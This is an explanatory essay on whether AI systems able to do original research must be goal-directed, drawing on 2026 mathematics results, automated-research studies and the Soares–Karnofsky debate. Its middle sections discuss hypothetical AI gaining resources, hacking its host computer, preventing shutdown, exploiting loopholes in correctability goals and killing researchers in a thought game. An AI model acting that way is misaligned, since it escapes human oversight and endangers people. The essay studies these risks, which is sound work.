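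The agents also got good criticism by sending drafts to AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. In about fifteen rounds that copy never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that human reviewers raised later. But it listed fatal flaws alongside trivial ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* had similarly found that partly trained base models learned to point out their mistakes before they learned to correct them. AI reviewers also concentrate on technical validity and pay less attention to novelty than experts do, according to research cited in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026).

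Two papers are a small sample, and stronger models have come out since. The graders knew that a machine had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approach to the question. GPT-5.6 Sol, run in OpenAI's own scaffold on one of the two questions, failed in nearly all the same ways, so the choice of model and scaffold probably doesn't explain the result.

Some AI-written papers have passed peer review, including one of three that a later version of the AI Scientist submitted to a workshop in 2025. Acceptance is weaker evidence of research ability than it seems, partly because reviewers often disagree. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and report only the accepted ones.

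### Mathematics in 2026

AI systems have quickly produced far stronger results in mathematics. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that GPT-5 had found published solutions that Thomas Bloom, who keeps the main list of Erdős problems, had missed. Within a year AI systems were solving problems that really were open. In Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*, the leading mathematician Timothy Gowers said that during 2026 these systems had gone from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of a top researcher.

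The best-controlled evidence comes from the benchmark in *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026). Bloom picked 68 problems, all open in August 2026, for their difficulty and interest. A model had to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. It had one attempt per problem, with up to 72 hours and $300. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5 and two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable solved none.

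Epoch AI then gave Astra larger budgets and more attempts, and varied the scaffold. Astra solved three more problems, bringing its total to five. It solved two of the five on every attempt and the other three only sometimes, so repetition helped. But 172 attempts at the remaining problems produced no solutions. Computing cost more than $220,000 in total, including failed attempts, or about $44,000 per solved problem.

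These scores probably understate the models' mathematical ability, because formalising a proof can take more work than finding it. For an earlier Erdős problem, on how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, an OpenAI model wrote an 18-page proof, and the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines.

In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results after posing about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. If so, elaborate scaffolding can't explain most of the results. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath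 Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of Bloom's 68 problems as solved, many of them in OpenAI's release.

The figure of 4,000 makes this release easier to judge than OpenAI's previous one. In August the company announced ten results from Astra in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. An OpenAI researcher acknowledged that Astra had failed to solve other major problems, but eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* noted that the company had not disclosed how many.

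### What has survived checking

Less than a day after the October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*). It also revised 14 others, and a company representative said it had published about half of the results without full verification (Fakti.bg, *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*). So few errors among 722 manuscripts would be remarkable if no others turn up, but mathematicians will need a long time to check.

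A Lean proof may not verify the argument in the paper it accompanies. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't match the argument in the accompanying paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

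OpenAI's next big claim was a proof that Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics behind most of particle physics, is mathematically consistent. On 10 November a committee of five physicists declared itself satisfied. They had checked that the Lean code addresses the right problem, but said they "do not claim to fully understand" the model's 1,147-page written proof, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

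Later in November an Anthropic mathematician, Levent Alpöge, said he had obtained a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article, adds that researchers have verified the proof, but does not explain how. On 23 November OpenAI and Anthropic each published a proof of a 1979 conjecture about which algebraic expressions are hard to compute. Three separate programs have checked Anthropic's version, but Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) found no public record of a full check by independent mathematicians.

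### Which picture fits which field

Many of the mathematical results look like recombination. The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, told Mint that ten Balabans would have finished the proof by the 1990s. He expects the unsolved half of the problem to take much longer because no comparable groundwork exists. Quanta Magazine describes an earlier AI proof that applied a branch of mathematics nobody had used successfully on that problem, and within days people solved other problems with related techniques. This is the defender's more innovative kind of research, which combines ideas from further apart. Some of the November results may go beyond it. According to Root.cz, several of them share a framework based on the geometry of tensors. That framework would be a new general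 tool, though it is too early to tell how new.

However, wide reading and many attempts were not enough by themselves. Every model in Epoch AI's benchmark run could search the same 476,000 mathematics papers, and four out of five solved nothing. That supports the commenter's claim that a scaffold needs a good enough model to work with. The gap between models may be smaller than this result suggests. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* (thezvi) reports that Sol and Fable later proved one of Astra's ten results in an ordinary chat window. But whoever asked them already knew the problem was within reach, which a researcher rarely knows at the start.

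In mathematics, models also avoid some of the hardest parts of research as the commenter describes it. People chose the 4,000 problems, and a proof is right or wrong, with no noisy measurements to interpret. The only synthesis left is explaining why a result is true and what follows from it. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London, quoted by 72news.ru, considers this kind of understanding the real purpose of mathematics. The AI proofs have provided little of it so far. The number theorist Dongryul Kim is glad to have OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, but he doesn't know whether anyone understands it.

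The defender's picture fits machine learning well where someone has already supplied a number to improve. The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study had no such number, and they failed at the choices and interpretations that the commenter considered hard. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading AI companies is this open-ended. OpenAI's Pachocki expects that AI could produce an avalanche of advances in pretraining as early as 2027, like the one in mathematics. He grants that deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does, but the field has often overlooked simple insights for years, and a model wouldn't need unusual taste to find them.

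Alignment research, which Karnofsky and Soares had in mind, includes both projects with a score and projects without one. Agents did well on the weak-to-strong project, which had a score. On the personas project, which had none, the agent produced a paper about a handful of traits that one reviewer thought the agent had hand-picked.

### How this bears on base models

All of the named models in these studies had been post-trained, and most used tools. Wen and colleagues call GPT-4.1 their "base model" only in the sense that they started from it. OpenAI has not explained how it trained the system behind the October manuscripts. A single prompt was enough to produce most of those manuscripts, so the ability was largely in the model itself, but we can't tell from this how much of it came from pretraining and how much from reinforcement learning.

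The strongest results are in mathematics, where reinforcement learning is easiest to apply because a program can check the answers. In open-ended research, where there is far less to reward, the same generation of models did much worse. We would expect this pattern if reinforcement learning had supplied much of the skill, but also if the training text recorded mathematics better than the choices researchers make as they work.

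Predicting experimental results may be the best place to separate the effects of scale from those of reinforcement learning, because it is the part of research closest to what a base model already does. Wang and colleagues' records are text, and each ends with a number. A base model could read a few hundred of them, followed by the description of a new experiment, and continue with the next number. If larger base models ranked the experiments more accurately than smaller ones trained on the same text, scale would have improved one part of research without reinforcement learning.

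## The argument that research ability requires goal-directed thinking

The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested did well when the next step was clear. They did badly when they had to decide what a failed experiment meant or whether to change direction. Gillen and Soares think that decisions like these are where research needs goal-directed thinking. Gillen starts from what it takes to get past an obstacle, and Soares from what a model would have to learn to predict a good researcher. Put together, their arguments run roughly as follows:

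1. Original research keeps producing obstacles that no plan or earlier example covers.
2. A system can get past such obstacles reliably only if it chooses its actions for the results it expects from them.
3. A system able to do original research therefore has goal-directed ability, whatever kind of training produced it.
4. That ability consists largely of habits that help with almost any goal, such as gaining resources, keeping options open, removing obstacles and reconsidering one's aims. The system will carry these habits into new situations.
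5. Restraint, meaning that the system avoids actions its developers would find obviously unacceptable, takes much more training to learn and fails sooner in new situations.
6. A system powerful enough to do such research is therefore dangerous by default.

The LessWrong footnote needs only the first three statements. Soares needs all six.

### New obstacles and the amount of reinforcement learning

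Suppose Alice's tool for switching off a neuron also damages the neighbouring neurons. A system that had only memorised her routine would carry on and record misleading results. To rescue the project, it would have to know what switching off neurons was for and look for another way to achieve that. Gillen thinks a system can overcome new obstacles only if it has some model of why actions lead to outcomes and chooses its actions to achieve a particular outcome.

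If he is right, the amount of reinforcement learning (RL) a system had makes no difference to whether it is goal-directed, once we assume it can do research. In a hypothetical example, 60 of 100 systems with heavy RL are goal-directed, and 5 of 100 with light RL are. If only goal-directed systems can do research, every system in either group that can do research is goal-directed, even though the second group looks much safer overall. Light RL would only make such systems rarer. A base model that could do research with no RL would also be goal-directed.

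The argument depends on whether only goal-directed systems can do research. A commenter on *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* argued that a large collection of heuristics, rules of thumb that each work in particular situations, can do human-level mental work without a long-term plan, and that Soares should have started taking this seriously by the time of GPT-2. Another reader answered that Soares doesn't believe such a collection could do research that matters. Since the mathematical results of 2026, the dispute is about more advanced work, but the results don't settle it because nobody knows how much planning the models did internally to produce them.

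Another commenter accepted that the argument applies to planning, where unexpected things keep happening, but was unsure whether it applies to design tasks. Research includes both. Keeping a six-month project going is planning, while writing a proof is closer to design, since nothing changes during the work except what the author has worked out. Success in mathematics may therefore be a poor test of Gillen's claim.

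### Wanting as a pattern of behaviour

Soares made a more general case in November 2023, in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. He uses "wanting" in a behaviourist sense. A system wants an outcome if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many obstacles, whatever is going on inside it. We wouldn't normally say that a blender wants to blend apples, but we might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. In this sense, a chess program wants checkmate if it wins however its opponent plays.

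Long tasks in the real world keep going wrong in unexpected ways, and a system that switched to a new goal each time would never finish one. Soares concludes that being good at long tasks and wanting things are more or less the same thing.

Soares himself says the claim feels almost tautological, and some readers objected to it for that reason. Suppose someone asks a language model how to get something despite the latest obstacle, and a program carries out each answer. The combined system meets Soares's definition of wanting, yet the model only answers questions. Another reader replied that this would still be wanting, though in a very safe form, and that people should settle separately whether future systems will have wants that humans can read and control. In the comments on *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, one participant argued that wanting is a matter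 of degree and that a suitably trained and prompted model in a scaffold already wants things. If the definition is that broad, research very probably requires wanting, but it no longer follows that research is dangerous.

Soares had given a long book series with lots of foreshadowing as an example of what AI was bad at. One critic predicted that AIs would learn to write such books without becoming goal-directed across situations, which could prove Soares wrong if his claim is about more than a definition. Another commenter wondered why foreshadowing should be hard, since an author can decide what will happen and then plant the hints.

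Some evidence supports the milder claim in Soares's title. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports that agents' scores on a simple test of adaptability correlated at 0.95 with their scores on SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix problems in real software. The results are preliminary, and more capable models tend to do better at most things. Both scores also measure ability, so the correlation can't show whether any agent had a goal beyond the task it was given.

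### Predicting Alice when her routine runs out

Soares and Karnofsky worked through the case of Alice using a simple picture of learning, in which a network is a large collection of small pattern-matchers and training strengthens the ones that improve its predictions. The network learns shallow patterns first, and eventually its remaining errors are in passages where Alice's routine gives no guidance.

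According to *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty*, Soares thinks the only patterns that help there are those in which someone works out how a problem fits into the larger picture, gains knowledge that will be useful later, or finds and deals with obstacles. The network can learn these from people doing all sorts of things, from repairing an engine to running for office. Besides facts about Alice, it would therefore learn general ways of getting things done, which it would keep using after training, on problems she had never faced.

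A network without these patterns would write text that sounds like Alice but makes no progress, such as a long description of what she has already done. Karnofsky calls this "ambling around". Such a model would be harmless but useless for original research.

The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study fit neither description well. They backed away from their most ambitious aims early, which looks like ambling, but they could remove technical obstacles. Perhaps overcoming obstacles takes many separate abilities, and a system can have some without the others.

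Soares and Karnofsky agreed that the smaller a piece of goal-directed thinking is, the stronger the case that a system would learn it. For example, you can learn to keep track of whatever is in shortest supply from almost any project. If enough small habits like this add up to something dangerous, it would be hard to train a useful system without them. A commenter doubted this step because many sets of instrumental subgoals may be very different from the worrying ones. Backing up data and preventing anyone from switching the system off both keep options open, but a system could easily learn the first without the second.

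Another objection is that pretraining never rewards a network for gaining real resources. A commenter pointed out that the calculation used to adjust a network's parameters doesn't account for the possibility of hacking the computer it runs on, so GPT-4 never encountered that solution in training. This is a good reason to doubt that a base model would learn to gain resources from its own experience. It doesn't rule out the scenario Soares describes, in which the model learns from text how people gain resources and later does the same.

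### Reflection on aims

Soares particularly emphasises *reflection on aims*. A researcher whose approach has failed has to ask what she was trying to achieve and why, and the answer may change what she is trying to do. She might realise that she only cares about Y, though she had always thought she cared about X. Soares finds it hard to separate adjusting a research agenda to fit one's larger goals from adjusting the goals themselves. He means that the system would develop new concepts and begin to think in new ways, as people often do in research, not that it would rewrite its own code.

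One commenter described spending several weeks trying to show that a certain probability distribution must have a particular form, then becoming convinced that it didn't. They asked themselves why they had wanted the result and looked for another way to get the same benefit, such as a more general form with slightly weaker properties. They do the same for dead ends that took an hour and for approaches that took years.

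The habit is harmless when applied to a theorem. But suppose developers ask a system to find a way of keeping AI correctable, and it discovers that their version of the idea is impossible. It will return to the goal it had in pursuing the idea and look for another way to achieve it. If that goal only roughly matches the developers' goal, any loopholes it finds are likely to be where the two differ.

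Even so, this commenter gave the argument much less weight than Soares does. They think Soares sees the slow part of research as noticing that a model of the problem is wrong and letting go of it. The commenter thinks the slow part is finding useful partial models among an enormous number of possibilities, and that replacing the wrong parts is then fairly quick. If so, a system could contribute a great deal while rarely reconsidering its aims.

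Karnofsky can imagine a system that is "dumb in many ways" and not very reflective, yet does arbitrarily good alignment research. He bases this on his own sense of how creative intellectual work happens. Another reader doubts that many top scientists have done a huge amount of self-reflection, and thinks ordinary incremental science is a good default for an AI.

The reviewer who had questioned the ten episodes of RL agreed with Soares on this point. The reviewer argued that even purely mental work requires people to plan how they will think about a problem, carry out the plan and reflect on their methods. This is a good argument that research requires goal-directed ability, but a much weaker one that it requires reflection on aims. Alice can decide that she needs a different statistical test without asking whether she still cares about neural networks. The reviewer's evidence for reflection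 on aims came from personal experience, since thinking about alignment had led them to reflect a lot on their own values.

*Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities* cites a study which found that reasoning models do less metacognition (monitoring and steering one's own thinking) than people, and do it worse. If the models that solved open mathematical problems in 2026 also have this weakness, at least some research needs less metacognition than people's experience suggests. That would support Karnofsky's position, though mainly for problems that someone has already stated exactly.

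### Why Soares expects restraint to fail first

Karnofsky imagined a model that imitates Alice because he thought this was one of the safest ways to build a capable system. Alice has some instrumental habits, but she wouldn't do anything terrible, and he and Soares agreed that a fully faithful copy of her would be safe. The reviewer was less sure, since plenty of people would abuse unlimited power. Soares worries that training would produce Alice's abilities well before it produced her restraint.

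Ordinary text may contain too little evidence about why people behave well. If Alice secretly wanted to turn the world into paperclips, she still wouldn't murder strangers for their money, because that would be a poor way to achieve her goal. A model that was badly wrong about her motives would therefore predict her behaviour almost perfectly.

Pretraining might do little to correct a model's wrong idea of Alice's character. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model with the right idea assigns her next harmless remark a probability of 99.9%, and a model with the wrong idea assigns it 99.8%. Their prediction errors (log loss, in nats) differ by only about 0.001. At a hard point in her research, a model that assigns her next step a probability of 2% instead of 30% has an error about 2.7 higher. Training would therefore push the model much harder to learn how she solves problems than to learn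 why she is decent.

Soares also expects that after training, a system that is bad at gaining knowledge or options will notice that it is getting nowhere and improve, but that nothing comparable will correct a gap in its restraint. Restraint also rules out some actions that would help with the task, so a system searching for ways forward will keep finding reasons to make an exception or to follow the letter of a rule rather than its spirit. Soares doesn't think developers could simply turn off the system's reflection, because the system needs it to make progress on unfamiliar problems.

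Karnofsky replies that the system only has to avoid egregiously awful actions, not share human ideals, and that a realistic amount of training might be enough to produce that restraint. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* also takes a more hopeful view than Soares of whether AIs with alien motivations could stay reliable enough outside their training data, but says it would be extremely dangerous to depend on this with AIs smarter than people.

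A reader of Karnofsky's write-up suggested that the system could regularly summarise its plans and ask a language model whether most people would find them obviously unintended or dangerous. This safeguard would help with the shortage of examples by drawing on everything the language model had learned about human values. But the reader assumed that the system actually aims to avoid such actions, and Soares doubts that training would reliably produce that aim.

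The reviewer thought Karnofsky's hopes depended on the imitation being bad in just the right way. A very good copy of Alice would take drastic action in the rare situations where she would, and a poor copy would be useless for research. The reviewer wasn't sure anything in between would be both safe and useful.

### Where the 85% comes from

Soares is about 85% confident in the combination of two claims, that useful research depends on instrumental subgoals and that restraint is much harder to learn. If he considered the claims independent and equally likely, he would have to be about 92% sure of each.

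Soares said his confidence came from playing an imaginary game against himself. The first player describes a way the trained model would do something terrible. The second names a passage in the training text that would have penalised any model inclined to do it. The first then proposes a subtler failure, and so on. The first player wins if the second has to invent exotic training text. The second wins if the first has to suppose the model learned unnatural concepts, or if the failure comes so late that the system could already have done its most important work. Soares admitted the game was tricky because the players make everything up.

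One reader tried it. The attacker suggested that a model of Alice might kill the researchers who make AI more capable, so that networks would stay easy to interpret. The defender replied that anyone who had read Alice's work would find this a terrible prediction. The attacker then proposed a bureaucracy in which no one in particular would be to blame for the deaths, and the defender thought this was too far from her usual work on neurons. The reader ended up slightly closer to Karnofsky's view but suspected that a more expert attacker might have won.

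Karnofsky could imagine reaching perhaps 70% after much more thought. But he didn't trust Soares to have thought the matter through as well as Soares believed. He also had the impression, though he said he was very unsure of it, that several machine-learning researchers understood the intuition and rejected it. The 85% is one informed person's judgement, and Soares offered no experiment to support it.

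Taken at face value, Soares's figure implies about a 15% chance that the imagined training would produce a safe and powerful AI, which falls between Karnofsky's two thresholds. If the chance were at least 20%, Karnofsky would think that more realistic methods might well turn out safe by luck. If it were 10% or less, he would expect safety to need a major advance.

### From goal-directed ability to a fixed goal

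Even if research requires goal-directed ability, it doesn't follow that a system able to do research has a fixed goal. The system could have a goal in every project without having the same goal in all of them. Soares's point about wandering off shows only that a goal has to last as long as the project does.

Moving from one claim to the other requires a further premise. Gillen argues that goals that vary with context tend to merge. Soares instead claims that the goal a system ends up with may differ from the one its developers trained it for or asked for. He compares this to human evolution, which gave people desires that led to many descendants until they invented birth control. He says he gives even less argument for this claim than for his first. Even if it is true, a system's unintended goals could still change from one context to the next.

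In *Alignment is mostly about making cognition aimable at all*, Soares, posting as So8res (2023), does predict that an AI will be oriented around a particular goal by the time it has fully become a superintelligence. A commenter questioned this because humans, the only general intelligence we know, seem to stay somewhat uncertain about their goals. The prediction also concerns systems far more capable than a good human researcher, so it gives little reason to expect a fixed goal in the first system that can do research.

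The defender of the AI Scientist was less worried about systems at that level, because it had taken little effort to get current ones to do research. Gillen replied that this assumed nothing would change as systems became as goal-directed as people. He saw two main possibilities for a huge number of automated researchers. They might be unable to direct research, in which case progress would depend on a small number of human research leaders. Or they might be a small civilisation of agents with their own goals, whom people would have to persuade to work on problems that weren't their own.

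The defender asked in reply where the AI Scientist's goal-directedness was. If pressed, the defender would point to the system prompt, the standing instructions that its developers wrote. Anyone can read them, and changing them changes what the system does. The defender didn't expect the leading systems to pursue the same goals regardless of their prompts, at least for the next five years.

Gillen's second possibility assumes the point in dispute, that the agents would have their own goals. They might instead be able to direct research towards whatever the prompt asks for. Gillen's argument about obstacles doesn't rule this out, since it shows at most that the agents would need to be good at pursuing that goal. But if Soares is right that training can produce other goals, reading the prompt won't reveal them, because the prompt contains only what the developers asked for.

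A system can also be dangerous without a fixed goal. Karnofsky and Soares call an AI dangerous if it is powerful enough to disempower people, aims at instrumental subgoals and doesn't reliably show restraint. Karnofsky notes that this is a weaker condition than maximising some simple measure of the state of the world. For example, a system could do harm by breaking into a server to finish one project, even if it no longer sought access to servers the next day.

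A system could also pursue long-term goals and stay safe. A critical review of *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* describes two ways this might happen, both compatible with the claim that research requires goal-directed ability. The system might want to act with integrity as well as finish its task, and its desire for integrity might be strong enough to win when the two conflict. Or developers might build its desires so that it wouldn't see turning against the developers as a good idea, even in unfamiliar situations. The reviewer also mentions not building systems that pursue long-term goals without people in the loop, and says that all three approaches face plenty of difficulties.

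### What would change their minds

Karnofsky proposed observations that should move him and Soares towards each other's views. In his view, Soares should change his mind if AI did some really useful alignment research under some combination of three conditions. One is that the AI's training resembles the methods of the time, next-token prediction with some RL from human feedback on top. Another is that at least some of these AIs still seem silly in important ways, or show few signs of reflecting on conflicting goals. The third is that everyone is still alive.

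To define "really useful", Karnofsky listed more than a dozen works he considered serious attempts at the problem, including interpretability papers from Anthropic and Redwood Research. To qualify, an AI would have to be the main contributor to a paper about as impressive, for its time, as one at the 20th percentile of that list. It would also have to show that it could wrestle with the problem without relying on what he called a "weird trick".

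Soares thought it was good to be this explicit, but he was less optimistic about getting a clear signal. People had often placed hope in alignment work that he considered obviously hopeless, so he and Karnofsky might disagree about whether a given paper counted. Karnofsky accepted that if they did, both would feel vindicated.

None of the results described earlier clearly meets this standard. The agent that investigated language-model personas worked on a question relevant to alignment, but its paper failed review. The Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher did better, but it had a score to guide it. Soares could reasonably say that trying many methods and keeping the best is not the kind of research he meant.

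The condition about training has also become harder to apply. Karnofsky allowed changes about as large as those between the original GPT-3 and Bing Chat, Microsoft's early chatbot. The reasoning models of 2026 have had far more RL than that, much of it to reward right answers. If one produced an excellent alignment paper, people could still dispute whether it was the kind of system Karnofsky had in mind. The condition about silliness is easier to meet, given the complaints about GPT-6.2 Astra's judgement.

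Karnofsky also said he would move towards Soares's view if AI were heavily used in research and engineering, and were often the lead author of work as intellectually interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature*, but had produced nothing comparable in alignment. The first part has arguably come true in mathematics, although checking is far from complete. By his test, the lack of comparable alignment research should therefore count somewhat in Soares's favour.

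The gap between models' results in mathematics and in alignment research shouldn't count for much yet as evidence for Soares's claim about reflection on aims. Most of the mathematical results appeared within a few months, so there has been little time for similar results in alignment. A simpler explanation for the gap is that much of alignment research has no automatic check like the one for proofs. Models could be worse at alignment research for that reason even if Soares were wrong.

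Some of the mathematics could even count against the link he draws between inventing new ways of thinking and changes in a system's aims. If the framework shared by several of the November proofs turns out to be a really new idea, and the model that produced it was still just trying to prove the theorem it was given, then at least one system will have invented a new way of thinking without its aims changing.

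## Whether reasoning, research skill and goal pursuit rise together in tests

If research requires goal-directed thinking, as Gillen and Soares argue, models that are better at research should also be better at pursuing goals. People use test scores to support three claims about this link. The weakest is that scores for the two abilities correlate across models. A stronger claim is that a model's score for one ability predicts its score for the other, even for models not used to work out the relationship. The strongest is that the same parts of the network produce both abilities, so damaging those parts would harm both.

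Children's shoe sizes show why these claims need separate evidence. Among children of all ages, shoe size correlates with vocabulary and predicts it fairly well, but having bigger feet doesn't cause a child to learn more words. Both increase with age, so the correlation would nearly vanish among eight-year-olds alone.

### How much one factor explains

To look for a shared ability, researchers often apply *principal component analysis* to a table of many models' scores on many benchmarks. This method finds the weighted sum of the scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible, then the best weighted sum for what remains, and so on. If the first sum accounts for nearly all the variation, that one number roughly predicts how well a model does on every test.

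Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, applied principal component analysis to the benchmark scores of 77 base models from 21 families. The eight benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and languages other than English. The first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in scores, and the first three for about 97%. The second component mainly reflected mathematics and code. Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute, so scaling up these base models improved a broad set of abilities together.

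The first component usually explains less of the variation in scores when the tests are more numerous and varied. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found that it explained 90% on five benchmarks. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a similar analysis of 156 models on ten benchmarks gave 75%. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* found about half, using data from the 39 benchmarks behind its capability index. The models also differed, so the decline can't be attributed to the tests alone. Earlier studies also disagree on the number of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* cites one that found three and another that found only one, and argues that such analyses need tests that cover most of the relevant abilities.

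Epoch AI's second component is the most relevant to research and goal pursuit. Models that score high on it are unusually good at agent tasks, such as operating a computer or doing an employee's work in a simulated company, but unusually bad at vision and the hardest mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's, and the lowest was GPT-5. This pattern suggests that solving hard mathematical problems and working through long tasks are not a single ability.

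The evidence for this component is weak because the component was only slightly larger than expected from random data. Many scores were also missing, and the analyst replaced them with estimates from similar models, which could make abilities look more closely linked than they are.

Epoch AI's analyst describes two explanations for the large first component. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would be similar in both worlds. The analyst took the second component as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents and its models had not become exceptional at mathematics as a side effect.

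These analyses include almost no tests of research itself. A model needs a score on every test to be included, and few models have attempted a whole research project. Kirgis and colleagues' study covered only two papers, which is far too few for it to be added. The analyses show that knowledge, reasoning and programming scores tend to rise together, but they don't show that the judgement needed to direct a project rises with them.

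### The effect of general progress

Newer models do better than older ones on almost any test, so scores on any two tests tend to correlate. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, where 1 means that two benchmarks put the models in the same order. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same kind and 0.68 for benchmarks of different kinds. Epoch AI warns that correlations tend to be higher when the tests cover models released over many years. METR's measurements, for example, cover models from GPT-2 to Claude Opus 4.5, and almost any benchmark would rank those two the same way.

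A standard formula estimates how much correlation is left after allowing for a third quantity, such as release date:

r(after allowing for date) = (r_xy − r_xd × r_yd) / √((1 − r_xd²)(1 − r_yd²))

Here r_xy is the correlation between the two tests, and r_xd and r_yd are their correlations with release date. If r_xy is 0.73 and each test correlates with date at 0.85 (an invented but plausible figure), the correlation after controlling for date is only about 0.03. General progress alone could produce nearly all of the correlation between the tests.

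Adjusting for date can also hide part of a real link if newer models are better at research *because* they are better at pursuing goals. A better approach is to change one ability deliberately, for instance by training a model only on mathematics, and see whether its performance on agent tasks changes.

### Predicting agent scores from simpler tests

Ruan and colleagues also predicted how well models would perform as agents. They fitted a curve from the components to scores on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of multi-step tasks, leaving out the best 10% of models. The curve closely predicted the scores of those models, including GPT-4, even though the models used to fit it scored more than ten percentage points lower. Programming skill carried a lot of weight in both predictions. But the models were all post-trained, because there were no agent scores for the base models of the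 time.

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) extended the method. The most accurate of its six approaches used a model's release date to predict the first component, then used that component to predict the agent score. It forecast that by early 2026, models with a simple scaffold would solve 55% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of real software problems. With the best available elicitation, the forecast was 85%. A model's general ability therefore only partly determines how well it performs as an agent. The forecast is also a poor test of whether reasoning and agency share a cause, because release date can predict both even if they have separate causes.

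*Before They Can Solve* (Yu, Bukharin and colleagues, 2026) tests the link for base models more directly. It compares how different tests rank ten public base models with how the models' post-trained versions rank on SWE-bench Verified. Ordinary programming tests varied enormously in how closely they matched the SWE-bench Verified ranking. HumanEval, which asks for short functions and had been important in Ruan and colleagues' predictions, produced a ranking that was slightly negatively correlated with it. This may be partly because a test that separates weak models from strong ones can be useless for comparing models that all do well on it.

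Yu and colleagues then built better tests from the records of successful agents. They replayed each record, ran the software's tests after every change to the code, and found the step where the tests first passed. They gave the base model everything before that step and measured how it handled the step.

| What the base model had to do | Rank correlation with later agent scores |
|---|---|
| Write short functions (HumanEval) | −0.39 |
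| Complete code using other files (RepoBench) | 0.83 |
| Predict every step of an agent's record | 0.92 |
| Predict only the decisive step | 0.96 |
| Choose the decisive step from four options | 0.90 |
| Produce a working step within 16 attempts | 0.99 |

These correlations are striking, although they come from only ten models. They support the view that post-training builds on something already present in the base model. But before the base model began, a stronger agent had explored the files, found the cause of the problem and often written part of the repair. A base model that scores well may therefore still be unable to direct a project, even though its score predicts whether it will be a good agent after more training.

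### Base models as agents

Yu and colleagues thought base models could hardly ever finish such tasks by themselves, because they handle the required tool commands badly. In *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training*, Qin, Huang and colleagues (2026) got much better results by formatting the task as a log of alternating thoughts, commands and results. Another model wrote the first few entries, and the base model continued from there. A program ran each command and added the result to the log. The base model got one short hint if it tried to finish without changing any code or kept repeating a command.

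With this help, six open base models solved between 7% and 37.7% of SWE-bench Verified on one attempt. The best, MiMo-V2.5-Base, solved 59.4% within eight attempts and solved 82 problems in all eight. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base solved 24.2% within eight attempts but solved none in all eight. So base models can explore, act and respond to results for long enough to repair real software, and the better ones do so fairly reliably. This is the best direct evidence that a base model can have some goal-directed ability, although the opening entries helped it get started.

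Size explained little of the difference. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base solved 7.4% on one attempt, while Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-Base, a newer model of almost the same size, solved 34.2%. Even the newer generation's 9-billion-parameter model solved 21.9%. Something in the training must have improved, but these results don't show what.

Qin and colleagues knew more about the training of their own 30-billion-parameter model, which they tested throughout pretraining. At the end of a stage with no agent transcripts, it solved 10.2% of the problems. The next stage added agent transcripts and used texts four times as long, and the score rose to 27.3%. Later stages raised it only to 30.7%. Because both changes came together, these results don't show how much each contributed. But most of the final score came after transcripts entered the training data, with no change in the network's size. If the open models were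 trained on similar data, their results are weaker evidence of what a model can learn from ordinary human text.

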